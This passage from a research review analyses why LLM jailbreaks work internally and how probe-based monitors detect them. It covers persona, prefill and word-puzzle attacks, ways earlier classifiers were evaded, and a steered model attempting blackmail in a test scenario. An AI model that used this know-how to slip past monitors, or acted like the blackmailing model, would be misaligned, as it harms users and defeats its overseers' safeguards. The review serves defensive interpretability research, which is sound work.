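| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

So a vector from one type of attack stopped nearly all the other types. In three models, much of this effect depended on the vector's harmfulness part, which suggests that many jailbreaks make the model represent prompts as less harmful. In MPT, removing that part made almost no difference, so the vectors must also share something else.

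The transfer is weaker evidence of a common cause than it first appears, because subtracting these vectors, like other steering towards refusal, could work whatever had originally prevented the refusal. The intervention also had side effects, including lowering Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points. More convincingly, adding the vectors caused jailbreaks much more often than adding a random vector did.

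Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much an attack reduced the harm signal and how often it succeeded. For example, a persona attack reduced the signal relatively little in Qwen but succeeded about 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the harm without refusing, or that its tendency to follow instructions might dominate. The first possibility corresponds to a blocked link and the second to response competition.

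This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues, since a signal can weaken without disappearing. The two groups also measured different things. Ball and colleagues averaged signed changes at the last token of the instruction, while the 56% and 72% figures combine positive and negative activity across many heads.

Kirch and colleagues are more sceptical of a universal mechanism because their probes often failed on attack types left out of training. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred more consistently. They also compared linear probes, which use a single direction, with small neural networks, which can detect more complex patterns. The networks predicted jailbreak success only slightly better, but steering based on them changed compliance more reliably. If the relevant features are non-linear, averaging activity into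 a single jailbreak vector could miss some differences between attacks.

These findings can be reconciled because the experiments measure different things. A jailbreak vector captures what changes when someone adds an attack, whether or not it works, while a probe for success must distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. If every role-play or suffix attack weakened the harm signal, their vectors would be similar, but that shared change would not help a probe predict which attempts succeed. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

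Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found both shared and distinctive changes in a larger study, *MechAudit-40*. They ran 40 attack methods on five open models and compared the activity in each layer with and without the attack on the same task. The methods fell into eight categories, some of which, such as hidden backdoors and poisoned documents, are not ordinary jailbreaks. A classifier using only the activity identified the category of an unfamiliar method 82.5% of the time, so different categories change the activity in different ways.

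Yet a single detector caught 81.1% of attacks by methods left out of its training and flagged only 0.70% of harmless runs. It still caught 78.1% when its training left out an entire category. The detector partly measures how far a prompt's activity lies from normal activity, so it can flag many attacks as unusual even if they prevent refusal in different ways. It also counts failed attacks as positives. Its success is evidence that attacks share detectable features, but not that they succeed for the same reason.

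### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averaging over many attacks can hide differences between requests and between attack types. So Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for a small set of changes that would restore refusal in an individual case. Their method, LOCA, compares a jailbreak with the plain version of the same request. It replaces the value of one feature at one token with its value from the plain request, recalculates which change would help most, and repeats.

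On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20. In early layers, most of the changes were at words or punctuation in the request. By the middle layers, more of them were at the markers that follow the request. This fits the idea that the model refuses only after information about the request reaches those markers.

In one case, a persona attack had gotten the model to answer a request about illegal weapons. Strengthening a layer 11 feature that is normally active on harmful requests did not restore the refusal on its own. The model refused only after a second change, which weakened a layer 11 feature associated with harmless requests for code. The attack had apparently hidden some of the harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task. Restoring refusal by weakening the code feature looks somewhat like response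 competition, but that feature may have represented the kind of task rather than a tendency to comply.

The explanation was less clear in layer 3, where refusal took five changes. Some involved features with no obvious connection to the request, such as one for text about newsletters and website cookies. The last change, which produced the refusal, strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this feature. They also found that matching tokens between the two prompts at random worked about as well as matching them in order, so the exact location of a change may be less informative than it seems.

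The changes also don't necessarily undo what caused the jailbreak. LOCA searches for any small set of changes that makes the next-token probabilities resemble those of the plain request, and several different sets could do so. It also measures refusal mainly by the first token. In about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks, the reply began with the same word as the refusal. One reply declined at first, then answered in the persona's voice. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods when full responses were checked in 50 cases.

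### Where a monitor could detect the failure

A monitor would need the harm signal from the middle layers as well as a comparison of refusal with compliance at the output, because the comparison alone would miss a blocked link. The detector built by Yin and colleagues might supply that signal, but it does not measure the tendency to comply, so it also flags plain harmful requests that the model is about to refuse, even though nothing has gone wrong.

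An upstream monitor would be most reliable against attacks that leave the prompt unchanged. In a prefill attack, the added words come after the request, so they cannot alter the activity already computed at the request's last token. Kwon trained a probe at that position in Qwen2.5 1.5B to rate harm from 0 to 1. The probe's average rating was 0.975 for requests that the model answered under attack and 0.055 for harmless requests, but only 0.49 for unsafe requests worded differently from the training data. Training on more varied sources raised the rate of false alarms on harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 12% to 64%.

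For attacks that hide the harm until the model states it, the monitor would also have to read the reply and act quickly. Kwon tested the timing by adding the harm direction to the model's activity during a prefill attack, over a window that covered the attacker's words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it during the first half of the window restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it during the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at twice the strength.

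## Circuit traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku: a late refusal and a blocked answer

Kwon controlled when the harm signal arrived, but in a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the signal arrived late without any intervention. The model started to answer a request about making a weapon, finished its sentence and then refused. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this reply almost word by word in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In a later study of the same model, a refusal feature interfered with correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

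### Attribution graphs

Both studies build on attribution graphs, which map the features that led a model to produce a particular token. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks that does roughly the same work with more interpretable features. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, then add error terms to cover whatever the replacement gets wrong. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

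input to feature j = Σ (activity of feature i × weight from i to j) + error terms

The graph shows the larger contributions as arrows, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features in that model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

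Graphs can also reveal inhibition. Features for being unable to answer a question seem to be active by default in Haiku, and features for a familiar name suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during a question about an invented person, the model made up an answer. So a model can learn to make responses inhibit each other, even though the softmax doesn't do this. The example also shows that some refusals are defaults that appear unless something suppresses them.

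Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their graphs don't show why an attention head attends to one token instead of another or why a feature stays inactive, and both gaps matter for the jailbreak.

### How the refusal came late

When a user asks Haiku directly how to make the weapon, features for the weapon and features for making things together activate features for dangerous requests, and then more general features for harmful requests and refusal. These promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

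The features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general harmful-request features respond mainly to conversations between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many kinds of harm and that later training connects them to refusal. Their suggestion agrees with evidence from other models that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps.

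The jailbreak hid the name of the weapon in a word puzzle. It asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the thing it named. The table shows how the reply developed.

| Point in the reply | Features related to harm | What the model was likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | No representation of the whole hidden word | Solve the puzzle |
| After the hidden word | Two relevant features at about 30% and 10% of their level for the plain request | Continue, with a negligible chance of refusing |
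| After restating the request | Features for making the weapon at about 80% of that level | Continue, with about a 5% chance of refusing |
| One word later | Not reported | Avoid giving specifics in about 30% of continuations |
| After the first specific detail | Not reported | Continue to the end of the clause or sentence |
| After the sentence | Harmful-request features active | Refuse |

The model produced the hidden word without first representing it as a whole, so at this stage it had no harmful request to recognize. Separate features each promoted part of the spelling, and their effects combined only in the output probabilities. The model also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which makes sense if it was assembling the letters independently.

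Once the word was in the reply, the model represented the weapon but not the request to make it. It had apparently not connected the word with the instruction earlier in the prompt. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar, and they happened to restate the request. The features for making the weapon became strongly active only after that.

To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of those features earlier, right after the hidden word. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon had much less effect. At every strength they tried, the probability of refusal stayed below that of compliance and never exceeded 6%.

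This supports the late-recognition explanation, since supplying the missing information made the model refuse earlier. It also shows that the path from recognition to refusal was working at that point. But the researchers set the feature to ten times the level it later reached on its own, so a normal level of recognition might not have been enough to trigger a refusal.

### Why did the model finish its sentence?

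Lindsey and colleagues describe the middle of the reply as a competition between refusing and completing the explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's less technical account, describes it as a tension between safety mechanisms and grammatical coherence. Once the model has started a sentence, many features push it to finish in a consistent way.

Two observations support this idea. Discouraging the model from using punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. And when the puzzle was worded slightly differently, the model was very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request. If such a small change could reverse the outcome, refusal and compliance must have been fairly close at that point.

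But it's less clear that a strong refusal was already present and being suppressed. At the end of the sentence, features that mark a new sentence combined with harmful-request features to promote the word "However". When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model usually skipped "However" and refused directly, but when they let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply.

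The end of the sentence therefore seems to matter mainly because it changes which words the attention heads draw information from. The heads might start to retrieve the harm signal from earlier words only at that point. If so, refusal was weak mid-sentence because the link from harm to refusal was blocked until the sentence ended. Alternatively, refusal may have been active throughout but too weak to overcome the pressure to continue. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure the harmful-request and refusal features mid-sentence, as well as the features for making the weapon.

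Kwon's experiments with prefill attacks suggest the pressure depends on how strongly the opening commits the model to an answer. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a long opening that promised detailed instructions. Safety training doesn't seem to create this pressure, since blocking attention to the opening words also reduced harmful content in base models, including one with seven billion parameters.

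### When the pressure sustains a refusal

The pressure to finish a sentence can also work against a helpful answer. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a version of the jailbreak that spelled out the weapon's name more openly, which Haiku refused. They had expected this prompt to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, but its graph contained no features specific to making the weapon.

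This suggested that the verb in the request hardly mattered. To check, they asked how to *detect* the weapon instead, which is harmless. Haiku refused again and wrongly described the request as being about creating weapons. It answered the same question when they asked it plainly or hid the name in the original puzzle. The spelled-out name therefore made the model more likely to refuse.

The false description seems to have come from the way the refusal began. After opening words that declined to help, the sentence needed to name something the model would decline to do. Making the weapon fitted, even though the user had not asked about it. The researchers tested this by strongly suppressing different groups of features:

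- When they suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with an accurate description of the harmless request.
- When they suppressed the features for the weapon's name, the model named an unrelated activity that it also refuses to help with.

The pressure to complete a sentence thus supports whichever response has already begun. In the Stroop task, by contrast, reading is the stronger habit on every trial. A further test would be to wait until a refusal has begun and then remove the continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found. If those heads carry a general pressure to continue, the refusal should become easier to overturn.

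The graph did not show why the model refused. Much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms, which researchers can't interpret. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out name resembled jailbreaks from safety training, but they found no direct evidence for this. The case also complicates the earlier explanation, because Haiku can evidently refuse without representing a request to make the weapon.

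### A comparison with human errors

The late refusal resembles a mistake that someone notices and corrects. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2022) discusses a theory of the error-related negativity in which people usually make such errors by responding before they have finished evaluating the stimulus. Similarly, Haiku had to produce its first token after a fixed number of layers, as any transformer does, and it had not assembled the hidden word by then.

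People and Haiku differ in what they do after starting a wrong response. In *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 30 people who identified letters by pressing keys under time pressure. Participants released the wrong keys sooner than the right ones, and the size and timing of the error signal varied with how long they held a key down. The researchers conclude that the signal partly reflects an immediate attempt to cancel the action. Haiku, by contrast, tended to complete the clause or sentence before changing course.

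The source of the new information also differed: in a flanker task it is the letters that should have determined the response, while in Haiku it was the model's own reply, which restated the request. The mistake therefore allowed the model to recognize the request, but it also left the model with a sentence to finish.

Entropy, calculated from the reported probabilities, gives a rough measure of how the conflict changed. If each point in the reply is a choice between continuing and declining to give details, the entropy is about 0.29 bits after the restated request (a 5% chance of refusing) and 0.88 bits one word later (30%). It falls towards zero once the model has given the first specific detail. The conflict faded here because the wrong response had taken over, whereas in the conflict-monitoring model, conflict after an error fades as the correct response takes over.

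Entropy does not measure how strong the responses are, so researchers could instead track the activity of refusal features throughout the reply. Neuroscientists have tracked brain activity in a similar way. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* reports that in one participant, activity at a cingulate electrode increased after the start of an error but not after its correction, though this result came from only 11 self-corrected trials.

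### Wrong answers after a harmful statement

In the second case, the model represents the correct answer but often fails to give it. In the November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

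They used a method that fills one of the gaps in the original graphs. An attention head compares features at the current position, called query features, with features at each earlier token, called key features. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain, the head's score for a token is a sum over pairs of features, apart from bias and error terms:

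score = Σ (activity of query feature i × activity of key feature j × weight wᵢⱼ)

A softmax then turns the scores for all the tokens into shares of attention. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, query features indicate that the model needs to choose an answer, and key features mark the correct option. The weights between them are positive, so certain heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward.

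Goel and colleagues first checked whether the harmful statement changed which answer the model represented as correct, and usually it did not. The "correct answer" feature became weaker but was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. But the heads no longer attended reliably to that option, so the problem arose before the model selected an answer.

The researchers traced much of this interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In other text, it is active when an assistant detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it interacted negatively with features that detect harm. For a typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

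Two opposing influences therefore act on the same heads at once. The invented example below shows how they could produce near-random answers, assuming a head attends only to the two options.

| Question | Option | Support for a correct answer | Opposition from harm and refusal | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | Correct | 4 | 0 | 4 | 95% |
| No harmful statement | Incorrect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
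| Harmful statement | Correct | 4 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Harmful statement | Incorrect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 55% |

Support for the correct option stays the same, but the opposition slightly outweighs that option's advantage, so the incorrect option gets a little more attention. As with the refusal direction, we can see this only by separating the positive and negative terms.

### Reversing the effect

Weakening the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they weakened it only in the query calculations of some middle-layer heads. This strongly suggests that the feature causes most of the wrong answers by changing where those heads attend.

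Changing the harm features gave less consistent results. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required changing more layers, starting earlier in the network.

The invented example shows why the second intervention can work. If the incorrect option also received an opposition of −3.2, its score would fall to −2.2, and the correct option would again get 95% of the attention. Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so the head can choose correctly even if both options appear harmful. Weakening a single harm feature on the correct option may fail because other harm features still lower its score. Goel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that harm detection is spread across more features and layers than the refusal signal.

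The base model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so the statements were not confusing in themselves. The study does not establish whether later training created the interference or adapted a mechanism that already existed for another purpose.

### Did the wrong answer win, or did the right one lose?

Haiku gave 62 correct answers out of 129, or 48.1%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Guessing between two options would give 50%. If Haiku had a consistent strategy of giving harmful users the wrong answer, its accuracy should have been much closer to zero.

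Haiku gave 67 wrong answers, but the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option in only about nine cases. So in at least 58 of its mistakes, the model represented the right answer but gave the other one. The result therefore doesn't mean that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

This looks more like a blocked answer than one overridden by a competing answer. The study identifies a mechanism that pulls attention away from the correct option but none that promotes the incorrect one. The model may have chosen the incorrect option only because it had to choose a letter. Support and opposition do compete within the attention heads, where both are active together, but this doesn't mean that two complete responses compete at the output.

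Haiku could also have reached the same average by nearly guessing on every question, or by being reliably right on half of them and reliably wrong on the rest. Repeating each question with the options in both orders would help distinguish these. Adding more wrong options would test for a competing answer. If the harmful statement only blocks the correct option, the wrong answers should be spread out or follow a general preference, such as one for the first option. If the model is redirecting the user, it should favour the least harmful alternative.

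The study also shows that refusal features can be active without producing a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues had found little sign of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B when it answered multiple-choice questions. In Haiku, a refusal feature stayed active in this format and affected which letter the model chose, so looking only for refusing words would have missed it.

Here, a refusal feature interferes with helping, whereas in a jailbreak the tendency to help overrides refusal. The study is therefore good evidence that opposing influences can meet in the same attention heads, but not that they do so during a successful jailbreak.

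Anthropic asks readers to treat both the April and November findings as preliminary. Goel and colleagues don't explain why the "correct answer" feature sometimes favoured the wrong option. They also found that uninterpreted error terms interact with the refusal feature. But they found similar negative interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, so the mechanism may extend beyond these questions.

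### Traces in newer models

Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable trace of a refusal in a newer Claude model. The closest example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes cases during training in which the model alternated between two answers. On one mathematics problem, it repeatedly calculated 24 but then wrote 48, the answer that training had mistakenly rewarded. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

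This resembles the Stroop task more closely than either Haiku case does. A memorized answer competed with one the model had to work out, and both appeared repeatedly in the text. But the graph traced only the memorized answer, so it doesn't show how strongly the two were active at the same moment.

Features that seem to have the same meaning can affect a model differently, which is a reason to be careful with feature names. Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared such features in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Two features both appeared to represent the colour green, but only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other mainly affected numerical colour codes. In Claude Haiku 4.5, strengthening one of several features related to desperation made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refused to take part in.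 Strengthening the other candidates did not.

The label "refuse and redirect" is fairly secure by this standard, because weakening that feature restored the correct answers. The harm-detection label is less certain, because weakening that feature on the correct option did not have the expected effect.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried a more systematic comparison, though in the older Llama 2 7B. They measured how much 30 attacks changed the strongest paths in the model's graphs. Larger changes were associated with success (r = 0.46), but the number of suppressed features was not. Only four attacks succeeded, and removing the three most important features stopped none of them. They compared each attack with a harmless request, often on a different subject, so some of the changed paths may reflect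 the topic.

Tracing refusals in current models may require a different starting point. The Haiku graphs began from the word "I" because that model's refusals were so uniform. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models also used fixed phrases, but newer models vary their wording more and often give reasons. Researchers could instead trace the internal signal that precedes the wording. In all seven models tested in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the model would refuse. For a jailbreak like the one in Haiku, researchers would have to repeat this measurement throughout the reply, because the model identifies the request only after it has started to answer.

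## Could a model be given a conflict-detection stage?

A probe that followed refusal through a reply could help explain a jailbreak afterwards. If it ran while the model was writing, software could also use it to stop the reply or change the model's activity before any harmful details appeared. Developers already run probes this way, but they train them to find harm rather than conflict.

### Harm, uncertainty and conflict

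A harm detector measures how strongly a model represents a request or reply as harmful. An uncertainty detector measures how evenly the model's support is split between responses, whether that support is strong or weak. A conflict detector gives a high score only if the model strongly supports both refusing and complying at once.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, scored the conflict between two possible answers to a factual question. Applied to refusal (r) and compliance (c), their formula is:

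conflict = r × c × (1 − |r − c|)

The product works like the energy formula, and the last factor lowers the score when one response is stronger than the other. The table applies the formula to invented activity values between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is the entropy of the two responses' activities after each is divided by their sum. The last column uses the conflict formula with harm in place of refusal.

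| Request | Harm | Refusal | Compliance | Uncertainty (bits) | Conflict | Harm against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak, harm signal persists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Jailbreak, missed recognition | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
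| Jailbreak, blocked link | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Request that prompts neither response | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the harm and conflict detectors flag any score above 0.5, the conflict detector catches only the first jailbreak, in which refusal is active but the model still complies. The harm detector catches both that jailbreak and the blocked link, where refusal is too weak to conflict with anything. Comparing harm with compliance also catches both. The harm detector flags the plain harmful request as well, but this matters little because the model would refuse it anyway. As expected, nothing in the table catches missed recognition.

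A harm detector therefore catches jailbreaks at least as well as a conflict detector in every row. A conflict score might still cause fewer false alarms. The harm detector flags the harmless request that sounds alarming, while the conflict score stays low because the alarming words have hardly activated refusal. But if those words had raised refusal to 0.8, the conflict score would be as high as for the jailbreak. A conflict score could also save computation by limiting closer checks to requests where they might change the outcome.

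Either use would require a measurement of compliance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) evaluates detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A detector that used Llama 3.1 8B's own activity scored 0.962. After researchers trained the model further and refitted the detector with ten pairs of examples, its AUROC changed by at most 0.006. Detectors that could not be refitted scored between 0.697 and 0.943. However, a detector that recognizes compliance does not necessarily measure how strongly a model tends to comply while refusal is also active.

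### Probes in deployed safeguards

The best-documented probes are part of safeguards at Anthropic and Google. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one language model to screen prompts and another to screen replies. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request across a long prompt, or by getting the protected model to reply in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. The new system judges each reply together with its prompt.

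A linear probe reads the activity of all the model's layers at every token:

score at token t = w · (activity at token t) + b

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. Their labels covered whole exchanges, but some replies start harmlessly and turn harmful later. They therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe rated as most harmful, so that training would not penalize it for rating a harmless opening as harmless.

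The probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activity. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

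Anthropic tested the system on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals. The table compares the system with earlier versions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

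| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

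The reduction in computation is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could partly be luck. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The probe also complemented the classifier, since their errors overlapped less than those of two classifiers.

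*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Long prompts were the main difficulty. If the 10 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 each and the other 9,990 tokens of the prompt score −1 each, the average is −0.99, almost the same as it would be without the passage. The researchers therefore used the highest average over any short window, which in this example is 5. The table shows how often three detectors made different kinds of error.

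| Detector | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe with short windows | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

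The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. Google could send about 8% of prompts to the larger model and get a slightly lower overall error than by sending all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their work has informed probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

The Google design resembles conflict monitoring in one respect, which is that an ambiguous score triggers more computation. But the probe scores harm, so a middling score could reflect weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't show whether refusal and compliance are both active. Anthropic's probe is a simpler harm detector that sends a case on whenever its score is high.

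Anthropic still uses this kind of design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. Anthropic says Opus 5's safeguards match those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Making such a probe work for many users at once is partly an engineering problem. Commercial systems process tokens from many conversations together and rearrange them at every step, so the software has to track which activity belongs to which conversation. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool that does this. The tool supports both probes that can stop a reply and probes that only monitor it, and operators can choose whether a reply continues if a probe doesn't respond in time.

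### Clashes between memory and context

Researchers have looked more directly for internal signs of conflict when a document contradicts facts the model learned in training. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) reports that linear probes could detect such contradictions in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper also describes steering the models towards either the document or their learned knowledge, so it covers both detecting a conflict and influencing how the model resolves it.

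The signal takes some layers to develop. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no trace of it in early layers. In layers 20 to 30 of Llama 3 8B, the pattern of activity also differed depending on whether the model then used the document or its memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers other contradictions, such as outdated information and differences of perspective. It detected most types in middle to late layers, with a score above 0.85 (1 is perfect).

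A monitor can also check for these conflicts as the model writes. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe for models that process images and text. At each token, the probe classifies whether a conflict is affecting the reasoning and, if so, which of three pairs of sources disagrees. Like the task-specific conflict signals in the brain, the probe's output could indicate where control should act.

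However, most of these probes learn to distinguish prompts that contain a contradiction from those that do not. A probe could do this by detecting that a document is wrong or surprising, even if the model represents only one answer. It would then detect a conflict in the input without showing that two responses are active.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each answer separately. They took the model's activity at one layer and token, inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the resulting text named the answer. An answer's strength at a given token is the share of layers from which they could recover it. If they recovered "Paris" from 60% of the layers and "New York" from 50%, the conflict would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

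They then tested whether higher conflict came with more control. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims and an instruction to trust either the user or its own knowledge. When told to trust the user, the model adopted the false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. In both conditions, the model followed the instruction more often when conflict was high, as conflict-monitoring theory would predict.

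This is suggestive, but conflict may not have caused the difference. The score can be low because the true answer dominates, because the false one does, or because neither is strong, and the mix of these cases could affect how often the model follows the instruction. The method would also be impractical as a live safeguard because it needs hundreds of extra runs per token.

In another experiment, the same researchers asked models to predict how strongly they represented each answer, on a three-point scale. Accuracy was 42% to 54%, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers artificially strengthened the false answer inside Gemma 3 27B, the share of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. A model may therefore have some access to its own competing representations, but too little for its reports to replace an external monitor.

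Other signs of internal strain may not transfer between models. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a measure of "tension" in small models as they followed a faulty line of reasoning. The measure nearly doubled in Phi-3-mini and gave a warning 57 tokens ahead, but it gave no warning in Mistral 7B or Llama 3.2 3B.

### Does any system measure conflict over a refusal?

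No published system appears to protect a model by measuring how strong refusal and compliance are at the same time. The closest is JBShield (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which uses two directions in a model's activity. The first separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests without the jailbreak, and the words most closely associated with it include "sure" and "yes". JBShield flags a prompt only if both directions are active.

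When JBShield flags a prompt, it strengthens the harm direction and weakens the jailbreak direction, so it provides both detection and control. Across five open models and nine kinds of attack, average detection accuracy was 0.95, and the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Calibration took only 30 jailbreak prompts.

JBShield requires two signals, which together detect harm combined with signs of an attack. This may be more useful in practice than detecting conflict, but it does not show that two responses are competing. The jailbreak direction is not a pure measure of compliance, because it captures everything an attack adds to a request, including its style. An ordinary harmless question also makes a model comply, yet should not activate this direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also points out that the direction is specific to one family of attack, so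 a defender would need to know in advance which family to expect.

Some systems draw on conflict-monitoring theory without measuring conflict. *PsychoAgent* (2026) presents a controller for AI agents that weighs emotional reactions and memories against the agent's standards of behaviour. The paper cites the theory as guidance for the design and claims only a functional similarity to the cingulate. The controller is not a defence against jailbreaks.

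Neither Yin and colleagues' detector nor Head Competition Steering measures conflict. To test whether measuring conflict would help, researchers could set a conflict detector and a harm detector to the same false-alarm rate, then count how many jailbreaks each catches among the requests the model would answer.

### Turning detection into control

The simplest form of control is to block the reply. Steering can instead make the model refuse and keep the conversation going, but adding a refusal vector to every request makes the model refuse harmless ones too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a test to prevent this. On the first pass over the prompt, its method compares the model's activity with a second vector that represents a condition, such as a forbidden topic. If the match is close enough, the method applies the refusal vector at every later token.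 It runs the test only once, so it cannot respond if the model detects the harm only halfway through its reply.

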